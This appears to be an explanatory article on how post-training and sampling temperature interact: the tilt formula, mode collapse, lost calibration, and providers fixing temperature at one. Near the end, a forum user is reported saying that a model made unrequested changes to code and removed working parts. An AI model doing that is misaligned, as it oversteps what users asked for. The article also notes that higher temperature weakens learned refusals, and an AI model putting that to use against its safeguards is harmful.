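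Suppose a model has learned exactly how shop staff answer complaints. Raters give a brief reply 0 points, an explanation 1 and a full apology 2, and the developer trains with b = 0.5.

| Reply | Staff | Trained model, T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reply | 60% | 1% | 7% | 17% | 30% |
| Explanation | 30% | 14% | 27% | 32% | 34% |
| Full apology | 10% | 85% | 66% | 51% | 37% |

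At T = 1, the trained model already apologizes 6.6 times as often as the staff do. Lowering the temperature pushes further in the same direction, because a sequence-level temperature turns the formula into

p(x)^(1/T) × exp(r(x)/(bT)), rescaled.

Setting T = 0.5 squares the part that came from people and has the same effect on the reward part as halving b. Lowering the temperature of a pure imitator optimizes only its likelihood, but doing so in a post-trained model also optimizes the reward harder, and the reward, like likelihood, is a proxy.

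Training on a reward can make a rare output common, which cooling a base model never can. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a certain plan, and only that plan earns a point. With b = 0.05, the trained model proposes it 99.8% of the time. Cooling the base model would have made the plan rarer. The formula never gives probability to an output that had none, but that is a weak limit when it can multiply a tiny probability by almost a million.

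The formula is an idealized picture of current training. Real training may not reach the best distribution, and p is often a model that has already been through SFT. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open model family, has no KL penalty.

Tan and colleagues derive a trade-off from it. In a large sample from the trained model, the average of log q is close to a fixed value. Since log q equals log p plus r/b minus a constant, the averages of log p and r/b have a nearly fixed sum, so sets of texts with higher reward are less likely under the base model. With a version of Llama 2 trained by RLHF to be helpful, Tan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between the average reward of a set of texts and its average log-likelihood. Among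 individual texts, the rank correlation was positive, at 0.38.

The trade-off holds for sets of texts that remain typical of the trained model, and Tan and colleagues resampled their texts to ensure this. Lowering the temperature without this resampling raises the sum, so it can increase both the reward and the base likelihood.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Preference training may also sharpen the base model directly, if raters like text partly because it is predictable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as

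r(x) = u(x) + a × log p(x),

where u(x) is how useful the answer really is and a is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. (They add a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this into the tilt formula gives

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + a/b) × exp(u(x)/b).

The derivation is correct. Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant and the first raises p to a power above one, which is equivalent to sequence-level sampling at T = b/(a + b). If a equals b, a trained model at T = 1 chooses among equally useful answers as the base model would at T = 0.5.

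To measure a, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Each pair answered the same prompt and was rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers estimated a at 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's odds of being rated more helpful were 42 to 47 percent higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when the two were equally typical. Part of this difference may come from a preference for clearer writing, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality.

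These estimates must be converted before they go into the formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted them to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. The equivalent temperature is then 0.97 with b = 0.1 and 0.78 with b = 0.01. Using 0.57 directly with b = 0.1 would have given 0.15. The measured preference sharpens the model, but it seems too weak to explain a severe loss of variety unless the KL penalty is very small.

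Many developers now use language models as raters, which could compound the effect if post-training also made models rate predictable text more highly. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found little sign of this in two families of small models. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, post-training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so it could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

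### Mode collapse and lost calibration

Mode collapse is a severe loss of variety in a model's output. The writer Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* includes two early accounts of how post-training changes a model's probabilities. In *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus described an OpenAI model that answered an open question nearly the same way every time. At first, janus blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on answers that raters scored highly.

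The other account is the calibration section of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's plots showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and much less so afterwards.

The tilt formula suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% probability and B 30%, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If training gives one point for a right answer, A averages 0.7 points and B averages 0.3. With b = 0.1, the trained model answers A 99.2% of the time. It gets more questions right, but its probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right.

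Zhang, Yu and colleagues later tracked the loss of variety through each stage of training in Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how much poems written from the same prompt differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues traced three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The Think version reasons at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

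| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT is a form of imitation, but the Think version's 2.3 million SFT examples came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Imitating two models leaves less variety than imitating the many people who wrote the base model's training text, which would explain SFT's large effect. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model and trained on broader data, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. In these cases, the model at T = 1 is still copying, but it is no longer copying people.

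Nik Khah and Bahreini sampled stories at T = 1 with top-p at 0.95, and their results fit this pattern. Stories from the post-trained versions of OLMo-2 had 7% to 9% lower surprisal per token, under an unrelated base model, than stories from the base version. For Zephyr, the reduction was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of the change came during SFT.

A model's output can improve even as it becomes less varied. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 fell from about 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts to 2.6, yet a judge model picked their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Models can also be too varied, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats this as a second fault that further training can correct.

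### Whether reinforcement learning mainly sharpens

If reinforcement learning on checked tasks mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely under the base model, its effect resembles lowering the temperature. A common test gives each model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If the trained model solves more problems than the base model with one attempt but fewer with many, training has probably made some of the base model's solutions too rare to show up in those attempts.

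Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say this happens often, with models doing better on single attempts but worse over many, and often losing skills they had before. Talwar and colleagues cite similar findings from 2025, and evidence that GRPO moves probability towards answers the base model already ranked highly. The success of power sampling, which involves no training, supports the same conclusion.

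The tilt formula shows why the resemblance is incomplete. In the earlier question, two right answers had probabilities of 30% each, one popular mistake had 32%, and eight rare blunders made up the rest. Near T = 0, a cooled sampler almost always makes the popular mistake. With a reward of one point for a right answer and b = 0.2, the trained model is right 99.6% of the time and still gives the two right answers equally often. This is because the reward distinguishes right from wrong, which likelihood alone can't do, without changing the proportions among right answers.

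In practice, those proportions tend to change. Common right answers turn up more often during training than rare ones, so they are reinforced more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that the penalty often doesn't prevent collapse. When the penalty is weak, or when right answers all earn the same reward, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. Equal rewards preserve the base model's proportions, so a right answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to a common one.

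The strongest evidence against the sharpening account is that the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety. But those models gained little on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 49% to 61% right in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think version. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy has less opportunity to narrow its answers. On the same problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's variety by 37% of the base model's level, far more than its average reduction across all tasks.

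All the Olmo 3 samples also came from T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so the comparison describes models sampled below temperature one. The evidence is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning can sharply narrow a model's outputs where one correct strategy dominates, but that much of the overall loss of diversity comes from the SFT examples.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring people back

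Raising the temperature doesn't undo the sharpening from post-training, because it divides the logarithm of every probability by the same number, whether a preference came from people or from the reward. In the complaints example, brief replies rise from 7% at T = 1 to 17% at T = 2. They approach one third as the temperature keeps rising but stay well below the staff's 60%, because temperature can't change which reply ranks first. Recovering the staff's behaviour would require dividing out only the reward factor or going back to the base model.

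Raising the temperature weakens the refusals a model learned in post-training, along with its other trained behaviors. If a model has only two possible responses to a harmful request and refuses 99% of the time at T = 1, it refuses 91% of the time at T = 2.

Raising the temperature does work where the tilt follows the base model's own preferences. It would exactly undo the sharpening caused by a preference for typical text, if that were the only change and the sampler could apply temperature to whole outputs. It can also repair calibration on two-option questions. In the example where 70% became 99.2%, sampling at T = 5.7 restores the 70%, and the same setting brings a question that should be at 60% to within half a point of the right value. But ordinary text sampled at that temperature would be gibberish.

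*Improving Diversity in Language Models* explains the gibberish. At most points in a text, people would use only a few of the tokens in the vocabulary, but a model gives every token some probability. Suppose 20 tokens are acceptable and share 99.9% of the probability equally, while 49,980 unacceptable ones share the other 0.1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the unacceptable tokens' share to 12%, and the chance of writing 100 tokens without an unacceptable one falls from 90% to about 3 in a million. The paper proves for a simplified model that, under mild conditions, coverage of human text falls once the temperature passes a certain point. Coverage typically rises a little before that point. The paper proposes training the model for wide coverage and then lowering the temperature.

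Even base models sampled at T = 1 may produce less varied text than they were trained on. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave models the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared the next two to four tokens they generated with the real continuations. By their measure, an OLMo model produced the equivalent of 297 distinct continuations where the training data had 339. Pythia and GPT-Neo, two older open models, fell short by about 8%. In all three model families, the gap was wider with top-p sampling and widest with greedy decoding. These continuations are too short to show whether the gap persists over whole documents.

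Changing the prompt can recover more of the base model's variety than changing the temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers along with their probabilities, which they call verbalized sampling. With this prompt, Tulu 3 after DPO kept about 67% of the base model's variety on poems, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states this way, its stated probabilities were only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. When asked for just one state, models kept naming California and Texas. So models seem to retain information about much of the original distribution after post-training, even when direct sampling no longer shows it.

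The stated probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without probabilities did about as well or better. On a set of simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Neither prompt makes a post-trained model imitate people again, since post-training also affects which answers it lists.

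### The temperature setting in current models

Users of some leading models can no longer lower the temperature. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. For the previous version, the AWS model card *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. The restriction goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7, for which OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, lists all three settings as unsupported. OpenAI had already fixed temperature at 1 in 2024 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model, according to its documentation.

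Google left the temperature setting available for Gemini 3. A user's forum post, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, quotes a note in Google's AI Studio that recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may affect reasoning. The user disagrees, complaining that at 1.0 the model makes unrequested changes to code and removes working parts. This is one person's experience, but a lower temperature can make unusual errors like these rarer.

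Users may lose little from a fixed temperature on some tasks. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. Across four recent open models, the share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. As with refusals, results on individual questions could have changed even though the average was stable.

A provider that fixes the temperature at one prevents users from sharpening the model further, but the sharpening and the effects of reward training already in the weights remain. People who run open-weight models themselves can still choose any temperature.
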